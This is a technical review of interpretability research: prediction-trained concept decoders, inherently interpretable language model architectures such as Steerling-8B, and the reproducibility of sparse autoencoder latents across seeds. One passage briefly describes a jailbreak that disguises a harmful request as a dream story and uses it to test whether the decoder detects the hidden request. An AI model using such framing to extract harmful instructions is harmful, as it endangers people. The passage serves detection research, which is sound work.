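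The training target is the actual next token, not the original model's prediction, so the latents can help the decoder even if they carry information that the original model has but doesn't use. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also trains a sparse code with a loss on tokens, but its decoder learns to reproduce the text of one step of a model's reasoning using the code for that same step.

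### Dead latents without a reconstruction error

Nearly a third of the latents died in a run of 72 million tokens. Huang's team tried two remedies, and neither helped. The first was to normalize the encoder rows before choosing the top 16 latents, because latents with longer rows tend to have larger values. The second was annealing, which starts with thousands of active latents and reduces the number to 16 over the first 10% of training. The team didn't try the usual auxiliary loss, which has dead latents reconstruct the remaining error, because it would have required twice as many passes through the decoder.

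They instead wrote an auxiliary loss that uses only the encoder. For each activation a, it finds the 500 latents that have the largest dot products with a among those inactive for the last million tokens, and adds

auxiliary loss = −(ε / 500) × Σ (wᵢ · a)

where wᵢ is the encoder row of latent i and ε is 0.0001. Reducing this loss adds a tiny multiple of a to each of the 500 rows, so these latents respond a little more strongly to similar activations. Eventually some of them reach the top 16 and begin to learn from the main loss. This kept over 90% of latents active at 72 million tokens, and the exact settings mattered little.

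The auxiliary loss makes latents active whether or not they help the decoder, but it doesn't seem to have filled the dictionary with useless ones. The average interpretability score and the number of concepts covered both kept rising when the loss was used. Without it, the score stopped improving, and the latents covered fewer concepts at 72 million tokens than at 36 million.

### Where the improvement stopped

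Huang and colleagues measured interpretability with simulation scoring on 400 random latents. To measure coverage, they took attributes of chatbot users, such as marital status, and checked how accurately the best single latent could identify each one.

With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the Predictive Concept Decoder did better than ordinary SAEs with either 16 or 50 active latents. The SAEs with 50 active latents then overtook it, mostly because its scores began to level off after about 100 million tokens. Giving it more active latents helped slightly at most and made its output harder to read. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter had no clear effect.

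The Predictive Concept Decoder differs from an ordinary SAE in three ways: its decoder is a trained language model, its loss depends on predictions instead of activations, and it has to predict later text. To find out which of these caused the plateau, the team trained two kinds of SAE with a KL loss and no language model as decoder. One kind had to preserve the original model's predictions on the middle tokens, and the other had to preserve its predictions on the suffix. Both leveled off like the Predictive Concept Decoder, at around 72 million tokens, and their coverage got worse with more data. The plateau therefore doesn't require a language model as decoder or a focus on later text, so the prediction loss is the most likely cause.

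Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction may be too easy compared with reconstructing activations, and so give a sparser training signal. An SAE for this model has to match 4,096 numbers on every token, so it nearly always has some error left to learn from. A prediction loss depends on those numbers only as far as they affect the output. Once the predictions are about right, the encoder may have little left to learn from most tokens. In the Predictive Concept Decoder, the decoder can also predict many suffix tokens from the ones before them, without using the latents.

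Some evidence fits this explanation. Increasing the number of active latents from 16 to 50 helped ordinary SAEs a lot but KL-trained ones much less, as expected if a few latents are enough for good predictions. Karvonen's results also fit, since 25 million tokens of KL training had about the same effect as 500 million.

Two other results fit less well with the idea that the training signal is too sparse. The team also tried training the decoder to match the original model's full distribution, which provides a target for every token in the vocabulary instead of just the one that came next. This should have helped, but in tests with 18 million tokens it made the interpretability measures level off earlier. The decoder's prediction loss also kept falling steadily during training, so the encoder was still learning to pass on more useful information.

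Another possible explanation is that a prediction loss constrains the latents too little. Braun's KL-trained dictionaries reached similar predictions with different directions for each seed, and a trained decoder can adapt to almost any code the encoder learns. More training could then improve the predictions without making the latents easier to interpret. To separate the two explanations, one could make the prediction task harder, for example by hiding part of the suffix. This should delay the plateau if the task is too easy. If the loss constrains the latents too little, adding a term that ties them to the original activations, as Karvonen's mixed loss does, would probably help more.

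The plateau is not yet well established. Huang's largest run used 144 million tokens, only twice as many as the run before it, while Karvonen gives 250 million to 5 billion as the usual range for SAEs. The plateau could also depend on the short 16-token passages or on this model.

### Latents for the decoder and latents for people

The team chose the 72-million-token version for their other experiments. They froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the original model's assumptions about a user, such as whether the user was employed. They trained it on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age.

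The decoder, which read 16 latents per token, did about as well as a version that could read the full activations. It did poorly when they replaced the encoder with their best SAE, which stayed frozen throughout. So latents trained alongside the decoder were much more useful to it than latents trained to reconstruct activations.

A test with known concepts gave the opposite ranking. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, the researchers subtracted the model's activations on an unrelated paragraph from those on a paragraph about the concept to get a direction for it. They found the 16 latents in each dictionary whose encoder directions best matched this direction, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the latents' descriptions were relevant to the concept. Both dictionaries nearly always had at least one related latent, but the SAE had more that were directly relevant. The Predictive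 Concept Decoder's matches for "denim" included a latent for mentions of jeans, but its matches for "dog" included one for "(s" as a plural ending.

The two results are compatible because the decoder can learn what any consistent pattern of latents means, even one a person would find meaningless. The test with known concepts, however, depends on descriptions of single latents. Huang and colleagues accept that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

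The decoder still described the concepts well. The team added a concept's direction to the model's activations on the message "Hi." and asked what the model was thinking about. The decoder named the concept much more often than the original model did.

The decoder also did well on some jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. One jailbreak disguised the request as part of a story about a dream. When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder recognized the harmful request about 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. On a more complicated jailbreak, the 16 latents left out a lot of information. The decoder's success rate more than tripled when it received the full activations, although it had never trained on them.

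### Checking an answer against the latents

The strongest argument for the bottleneck is that people can check the decoder's answers. Llama's refusals of 50 harmful requests usually expressed concern for the user's safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active latents included "mentions of legal or formal contexts".

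That is weak support, because the same description also lists the period as a token that activates the latent. A latent that responds to periods could be active on many harmless requests, so the researchers would need to compare its activity on harmful and harmless requests.

The evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related latents were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work at Transluce found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, so there is evidence that the model confuses the numbers with dates that doesn't depend on the decoder's answers or on descriptions of latents.

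## Building concept layers into the language model, 2022 to 2026

Training a dictionary on prediction still leaves the language model frozen. Another approach is to train the language model itself so that some of its units are readable. Those units are part of the model's computation, so there is no need to check whether a separate dictionary describes that computation correctly. But next-token training alone doesn't produce readable units, and most of these designs differ in what they add to that training.

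### What the next-token loss ignores

Suppose a layer has a unit for French with value f₁ and direction d₁, and a unit for legal text with value f₂ and direction d₂. Two mixed units could produce exactly the same sum:

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ = ½(f₁ + f₂)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(f₁ − f₂)(d₁ − d₂)

The model can make the same predictions whether or not its units are nameable, so the next-token loss doesn't favor nameable units. A sparsity constraint can favor one set of units over another, but absorption shows that the sparsest units aren't always the nameable ones.

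A well-named unit can also carry information beyond its label in how strongly it activates, a problem called leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. If the unit takes the value 0.9 for women's sports and 0.7 for men's, the rest of the model can use the difference to distinguish them. Information can also leak through any path that bypasses the concept layer.

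### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the nonlinear function in the MLP block:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each value by its share, so a neuron's output depends on how its value compares with the others. In a layer of four neurons, a concept with its own neuron might have the values 4, 0, 0, 0. These become about 3.8, 0, 0, 0, and the concept keeps 95% of its strength. If two neurons share the concept equally, the values 2, 2, 0, 0 become about 0.88, 0.88, 0, 0, and it keeps 44%.

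Raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from could interpret about 60% of neurons in most SoLU models, compared with about 35% in ordinary ones. SoLU reduced performance little or not at all, but only after Elhage and colleagues added a normalization step that rescales the layer's output. That step also lets the model spread a concept thinly over several neurons and restore its strength afterwards. For example, it turns outputs of 0.88, 0.88, 0, 0 into 1, 1, −1, −1, and would do the same to 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0. They found evidence that SoLU made some features easier to see while hiding others.

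### Word senses with fixed effects

Hewitt and colleagues took a different route in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). A Backpack learns several "sense vectors" for each word in its vocabulary, 16 in their main model, and these don't change with context. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o = sum over words j and senses ℓ of α(ℓ, j) × C(xⱼ)ℓ

Here C(xⱼ)ℓ is sense ℓ of word j, and α is a non-negative weight that depends on the context. The model multiplies o by a single matrix to score each possible next token. Each sense therefore always raises the scores of the same tokens, and context changes only the size of the effect. For example, a sense of "Paris" that raises the score of "France" by 2 at full weight raises it by 1 at half weight.

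A Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a standard transformer with 124 million. Its sense vectors matched human judgments of word similarity better than the word embeddings of a transformer with 6 billion parameters. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the design to Chinese, where the senses of single characters combined into the meanings of words.

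A Backpack's weights are hard to explain because they come from an ordinary transformer, which isn't designed to be interpretable. A reader can see that one sense of "Paris" contributed to a prediction, but not why the context gave it so much weight. For a 500-word passage, the reader would also have 8,000 weighted senses to inspect for each prediction.

### Codes and small experts

*Codebook Features*, by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), removes strengths altogether. It fine-tunes an existing model with a codebook, a learned list of vectors, at each layer:

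1. Compare the activation with every code in the list.
2. Pick the few codes that point in the most similar directions.
3. Replace the activation with the plain sum of those codes.

A code is either on or off, so its strength can't carry extra information, although combinations of codes still can. In a test on sequences from a known system with more states than the network had neurons, individual codes matched individual states. In language models of up to 410 million parameters, the team found codes for recognizable topics and could change the topic of generated text by switching them on. They described the loss in performance as modest.

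*Monet*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024), divides each MLP block into 262,144 tiny networks called experts and uses a few of them on each token. Storing that many separately would take far too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves, one from each of two sets of 512, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. Monet models with up to 4.1 billion parameters performed about as well on benchmarks as ordinary transformers of similar size.

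To test readability, the researchers removed the experts most associated with one subject or programming language. This hurt performance on that subject or language much more than on others. This result is good evidence that groups of experts specialize, but weaker evidence that each expert stands for one concept.

### Borrowed concepts and missing connections

Meta's CoCoMix takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder already trained on a smaller model. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), Tack and colleagues used one trained on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The new model learns to predict both the next token and which of the autoencoder's latents matter most for that token. It compresses the predicted concepts into one vector and inserts that vector among its own activations.

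A 1.38-billion-parameter model trained with CoCoMix matched the performance of ordinary training while using 21.5% fewer tokens. Researchers could also steer its output by changing the predicted concepts. But any gaps in the original dictionary remain in these concepts, and the model still uses ordinary activations alongside them, so most of the computation can bypass the readable concepts.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of connections instead of the number of active units. After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

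The team trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss, and the researchers could explain some of them neuron by neuron. This evidence is unusually complete because it covers how a calculation works as well as what its units respond to. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar ability. Training models to be sparse may also be partly unnecessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary models can be as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

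### Concept bottlenecks

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model are named before training. In the original design, which Koh and colleagues published in 2020 for classifiers, the network first predicts a list of labeled concepts and then uses only those to predict the answer. One loss compares the predicted concepts with their labels, and another compares the predicted answer with the correct one. The answer loss can push extra information into the concept values, a known problem called leakage. To address this, Koh and colleagues trained the second stage on the true concept labels instead of the network's own predictions.

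Labels aren't strictly necessary. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) took a trained image classifier, broke its activations into 3,000 directions without labels, and trained a new final layer on them. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from 80.9% to 79.0%, and the new layer used only 21 concepts per image on average. But this design replaces only the last step of a frozen network, as a dictionary would.

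No fixed list of labeled concepts covers everything a language model needs to predict the next word. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues proposed adding an unlabeled channel to carry the rest. Because the model could then put everything in the unlabeled channel and ignore the labeled one, they also added an orthogonality penalty, which pushes the unlabeled directions to be perpendicular to the labeled ones.

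Perpendicular directions can still carry the same information, as when two units always switch on together. A later version of the penalty targets the covariance between the two channels, which would detect that case but can still miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose a labeled unit takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and an unlabeled unit is on only when the labeled one is at 0.5. Their covariance is zero, although the labeled unit completely determines the unlabeled one.

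### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built this compromise into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works through text in blocks of 64 tokens. The team also added the same concept layer to ordinary next-token models in smaller experiments.

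The team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the resulting 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 labels, nearly all of them for subject matter. A smaller model then labeled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. In one test, people tried to name concepts after seeing only the words most typical of each, and they found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases. In a second test, on 34 concepts, they rated the machine-written names slightly above names written by other people.

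The concept layer sits between the transformer's last layer and its output. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

1. For the labeled part k̂, a small network gives each of the 33,732 labels a value between 0 and 1, and the layer adds up the labels' learned directions in those proportions.
2. For the discovered part û, a second network does the same with 101,196 concepts that have no labels.
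3. The leftover ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û.

In the final model, at most 32 labeled and 128 discovered concepts are active on a token. Because the output step is linear, any token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts and the leftover.

That exactness is less impressive than it sounds. Since ε is defined as the remainder, h̄ always equals h when the model runs normally, and the same would be true if k̂ and û were meaningless. What matters is how training shapes the parts. It uses four losses with equal weight:

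- The prediction loss measures how well the model fills in the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the labeled values with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its values for the separate tokens. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64 that the concept is present.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between û and what remains of h after subtracting the directions of the true labels.
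- The independence loss penalizes covariance between k̂ and û.

During training, the team also randomly deleted the leftover part of the time so that the model would rely on it less.

To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's own concept values with the true labels. In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, they compared doing this half the time throughout training with phasing it out early. Prediction loss and benchmark scores were the same either way. But when a language model rated how well each concept's direction matched its name, the average was 3.7 out of 5 for one method and 2.6 for the other. Two models can therefore predict text equally well even though one has much less readable concepts, as you would expect if training a model to predict text doesn't make its concepts more readable.

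### What the concept layer costs

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had described an earlier version with no leftover, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. In the 2026 experiments, training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the leftover raised its loss substantially and lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from 36% to about 31%, so the team kept the leftover. By contrast, Guide Labs reported in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that deleting the leftover from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

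To see how much the concept layer hurts performance at different model sizes, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models with and without it. The underlying transformers ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. In the next-token models, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. In the diffusion models, it lowered the loss by about 12% without the layer and 15% with it.

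The concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% at 8 billion parameters, so the smallest models start at an unusual disadvantage. The authors acknowledge that this probably makes the improvement look too steep, so the trend doesn't mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. The authors' main conclusion is that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, and the results support that over the range tested.

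The compute budgets listed for the concept models differ by a factor of only 31, although the paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Its loss was 2.72, compared with a prediction of 2.61, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

The team compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer, so it is uncertain how much the layer lowers performance at full size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B scored 48.2%, Llama 3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%, and all three used at least twice as much training compute.

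### How much of a prediction runs through concepts

The team measured the share of each prediction that comes from concepts by taking the absolute size of each part's contribution to a token's score. The paper combines the labeled and discovered parts into one figure:

| Steerling-8B | After main training | After further training on math and code | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled and discovered concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
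| Leftover | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Match between directions and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between labeled and discovered parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

Large contributions that cancel out can inflate the share. If the labeled part adds 10 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the leftover adds 1, the concepts' share is 19/20, or 95%, but half of the final score of 2 comes from the leftover. Combining the two kinds of concept also hides how much of the prediction depends on the labeled ones. The discovered part learns to reproduce almost everything the labels miss, so it could account for most of the total.

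The figure for detecting labeled concepts is also hard to interpret. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, averaged over all 33,732 labels, but almost all of those labels are absent from any given passage. The labeling model gives each passage roughly eight labels, and at that rate, assigning every label the same tiny probability would already produce a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' other measure is more informative. Steerling-8B ranked a passage with a given concept above one without it about 96% of the time.

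The discovered concepts come closest here to unsupervised concept discovery. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens they favor most. Examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. Most labeled concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45 on how coherent their tokens are, while most discovered ones scored between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear, but it judged lists of favored tokens, not whether a concept is active in the right places.

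Readability mostly improved with scale. Larger models detected labeled concepts better and kept the two parts more separate, while more training text brought the concepts' directions closer to their names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B separated the two parts better than predicted from compute alone, with an overlap of 1.55 instead of 2.16. But the formula that treats model size and training data separately, which fits the small models better, predicted an overlap of 0.62, so the separation was worse than that formula predicted.

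Having a direction for each concept didn't guarantee control over the output either. After the main training, the team steered the model by adding concepts' directions to its activations, and had a judge score the text for the concept and for quality, each from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the quality was much lower (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the team steered. The team then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

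### Where the concepts come from

| Design | What it learns from | What encourages readable units |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Next-token prediction | Competition between neurons |
| Backpack | Next-token prediction | Fixed senses for each word |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Next-token prediction | Very few connections |
| Codebook features | Next-token prediction and reconstruction | A few codes that are on or off |
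| Monet | Next-token prediction and terms that balance the use of experts | Many small experts |
| CoCoMix | Next-token prediction and another model's SAE latents | Concepts from an existing dictionary |
| Steerling-8B | Hidden-token prediction, labels, reconstruction and independence | Labels, and a separate channel for the rest |

Only SoLU, Backpacks and weight-sparse transformers learn their units from next-token prediction alone. Prediction determines which information the units keep, and the architecture limits the form it can take. Weight-sparse transformers have the strongest evidence of readability, but only in small models, and they are very inefficient. SoLU and Backpacks lose little efficiency but leave a large part of the computation unreadable.

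Steerling-8B is much larger than the models in most of these studies, and its labeled concepts get their meanings from the labels. The training setup stops the prediction loss from adjusting the network that finds its discovered concepts, so that network is trained for reconstruction and independence instead. The discovered concepts are therefore more like the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the language model than concepts learned from predicting text.

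## Whether repeated training runs learn the same dictionary, 2025 to 2026

Steerling-8B's discovered concepts and an ordinary SAE's latents have no labels to fix their meaning, so a second training run could learn different ones. "Converged" can therefore mean either that a dictionary's loss has stopped improving or that a run with another seed learns the same latents. The loss has many low points, each with its own set of directions, so two runs can reach equally good losses with different dictionaries.

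*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data always end with nearly the same directions and codes, apart from the latents' order and signs. Real runs can only approximate this ideal, some more closely than others. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained transformers, so some of the disagreement they found could have come from the transformers. The newer studies keep the language model fixed and retrain only the dictionary.

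### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers have to pair up the latents in two dictionaries before comparing them. They usually do this using the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common cut-off for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. That is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But it is a loose standard, because at 0.7 one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

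The simplest method gives each latent its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, even if several latents get the same neighbor. This is many-to-one matching. The alternative is one-to-one matching, in which the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Take two latents in dictionary A and two in dictionary B, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
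| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so both pass the 0.7 cut-off. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because that totals 1.2 while the reverse pairing totals 1.0, and only A1 passes. The two methods could therefore disagree a lot if one dictionary had many near-copies of the same latent, but in practice they have given almost the same results.

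### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents across runs by applying the Hungarian algorithm once to the encoder rows and once to the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (2025) compared two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights, but the dictionaries shared just 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

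The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were compared. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that further runs will keep adding new latents.

Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a latent for short groups of characters inside longer words, with a similarity of about 0.1. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but someone who trains only one dictionary will miss some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model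 uses.

The overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training. The researchers doubted that absorption was the main cause of the differences between runs, partly because absorption is worse in sparser dictionaries, but the sparser ones agreed more across runs. TopK dictionaries agreed less across runs than ReLU and Gated ones trained with the L1 penalty.

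Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M's residual stream, and TopK and BatchTopK learned the most similar features across seeds. For TopK, features matched one-to-one between runs had an average similarity of 0.80.

That figure is favorable because the team tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement. Rarely active latents also affect the ranking. In the TopK dictionaries, latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51 similarity with their partners, while the most active group averaged 0.96. The standard ReLU dictionary had more of these rare latents, which lowered its average. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) mentions different numbers of dead latents as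 a possible cause of the conflict between the two studies but leaves it unresolved.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

With only a few runs, researchers can't tell a latent that recurs half the time from one that nearly always does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, varying only the starting weights. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, the team counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7.

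On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were "stable", meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The other 38% fell between these groups, which is more than Gerasimov and colleagues suggest when they describe the distribution as two separate groups with relatively few latents in the middle. These latents must have reappeared in about 60% of runs on average to produce the overall mean of 75%.

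Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The team removed some randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents caused a much larger drop in explained variance and in the model's ability to predict the next token. The unstable latents' lower activity can't explain this difference, because four of them are together active more often than one stable latent. The reconstruction and the model's predictions evidently depend mostly on stable latents.

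Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often responded to phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

Gerasimov's team then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stable latents disappeared, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretability scores often fail to do.

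Longer training reduced the instability but didn't remove it. The unstable share fell at first and then leveled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. The design of the dictionary made a bigger difference:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
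| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k. In this table, the designs that reconstruct better are also less stable. The same trade-off appears within TopK, where raising k from 32 to 80 improved explained variance but increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. These results support Paulo and Belrose's findings on ReLU and TopK.

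The unstable share varied a lot between models and layers. It was 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47% in a dictionary of 65,536 latents for a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Dictionary width had no consistent effect, although in an early layer of GPT-2 the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew fourfold.

### The same plane with different axes

An unstable latent could be noise. It could also belong to a region that every run finds but divides up differently.

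One dictionary might cover a plane with two perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another uses the same pair turned by 45 degrees, roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both reconstruct the point (1, 3) exactly, the first with latent values of 1 and 3 and the second with about 2.83 and 1.41. Yet no direction in one dictionary has a similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other, so the latents only just pass as matches. With three perpendicular directions, a rotation can lower the best similarity to 0.67, and then every latent counts as missing from the other dictionary.

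Sparsity often determines which of these dictionaries a training run learns. If most activations lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first dictionary can represent each of them with one latent, while the second needs two. Sparsity doesn't determine the choice when the data have no such preferred axes, or when the preference is too weak to affect training.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents effectively filled 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of one dictionary's unstable latents also approximated the unstable latents of a second dictionary nearly as well as the second dictionary's own main dimensions did.

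The shared region is large, however, with roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of a vector's squared length on average. We know that unstable latents fall in this region, but not which directions within it, if any, the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, eight of them present at a time. Eighty features were ordinary random directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar subspaces for them. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to cause this kind of instability, though the team acknowledges this doesn't prove that crowding causes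 all the instability in real models.

### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

If reconstruction and latents settled at the same rate, a flat loss curve would be a good sign that the dictionary was finished. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for matching. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B:

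| Activations used | Loss recovered, relative to the reference | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also at least 0.7 similar in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.007 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | −0.002 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | −0.002 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 25 million activations, loss recovered was within 0.002 of the reference. If deleting the layer raised the next-token loss by 10, that gap would be a difference of only 0.02 in loss. But fewer than a fifth of the latents met the strict standard, and the share was still rising quickly at 50 million. ReLU dictionaries had more strict matches, and their share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. BatchTopK dictionaries for Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M had fewer, reaching 18% and 15% at 50 million.

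Having the same partner can mean very little, so the third column may be less encouraging than it looks. In one ReLU dictionary, a latent for medical words had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

Other tests showed little of this difference. At 50 million activations, BatchTopK's automated interpretability score was within 0.003 of the reference on average, and the tests of concept detection and absorption showed no significant difference. A dictionary can therefore look fully trained on the usual benchmarks while its individual latents are still changing.

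It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from having less data. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of optimization steps fixed, which would separate the effect of less data from the effect of less training. But they also say that training used each selected activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The two statements can't both be true at that batch size, so the smaller runs may also have had far fewer steps.

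The runs may not have been fully independent either. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. If they did, fully independent runs would probably agree even less.

The choice of activations mattered as well as the number. Ghosh's team tried picking the activations farthest from those already chosen, instead of picking at random. This improved automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse. The method tended to pick unusually long activation vectors, so the training data no longer resembled ordinary text.

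### Why the headline figures differ

| Study | Model and dictionary | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Share with the same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 similar | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | The same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Average similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |
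| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Share with a decoder direction at least 0.7 similar, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
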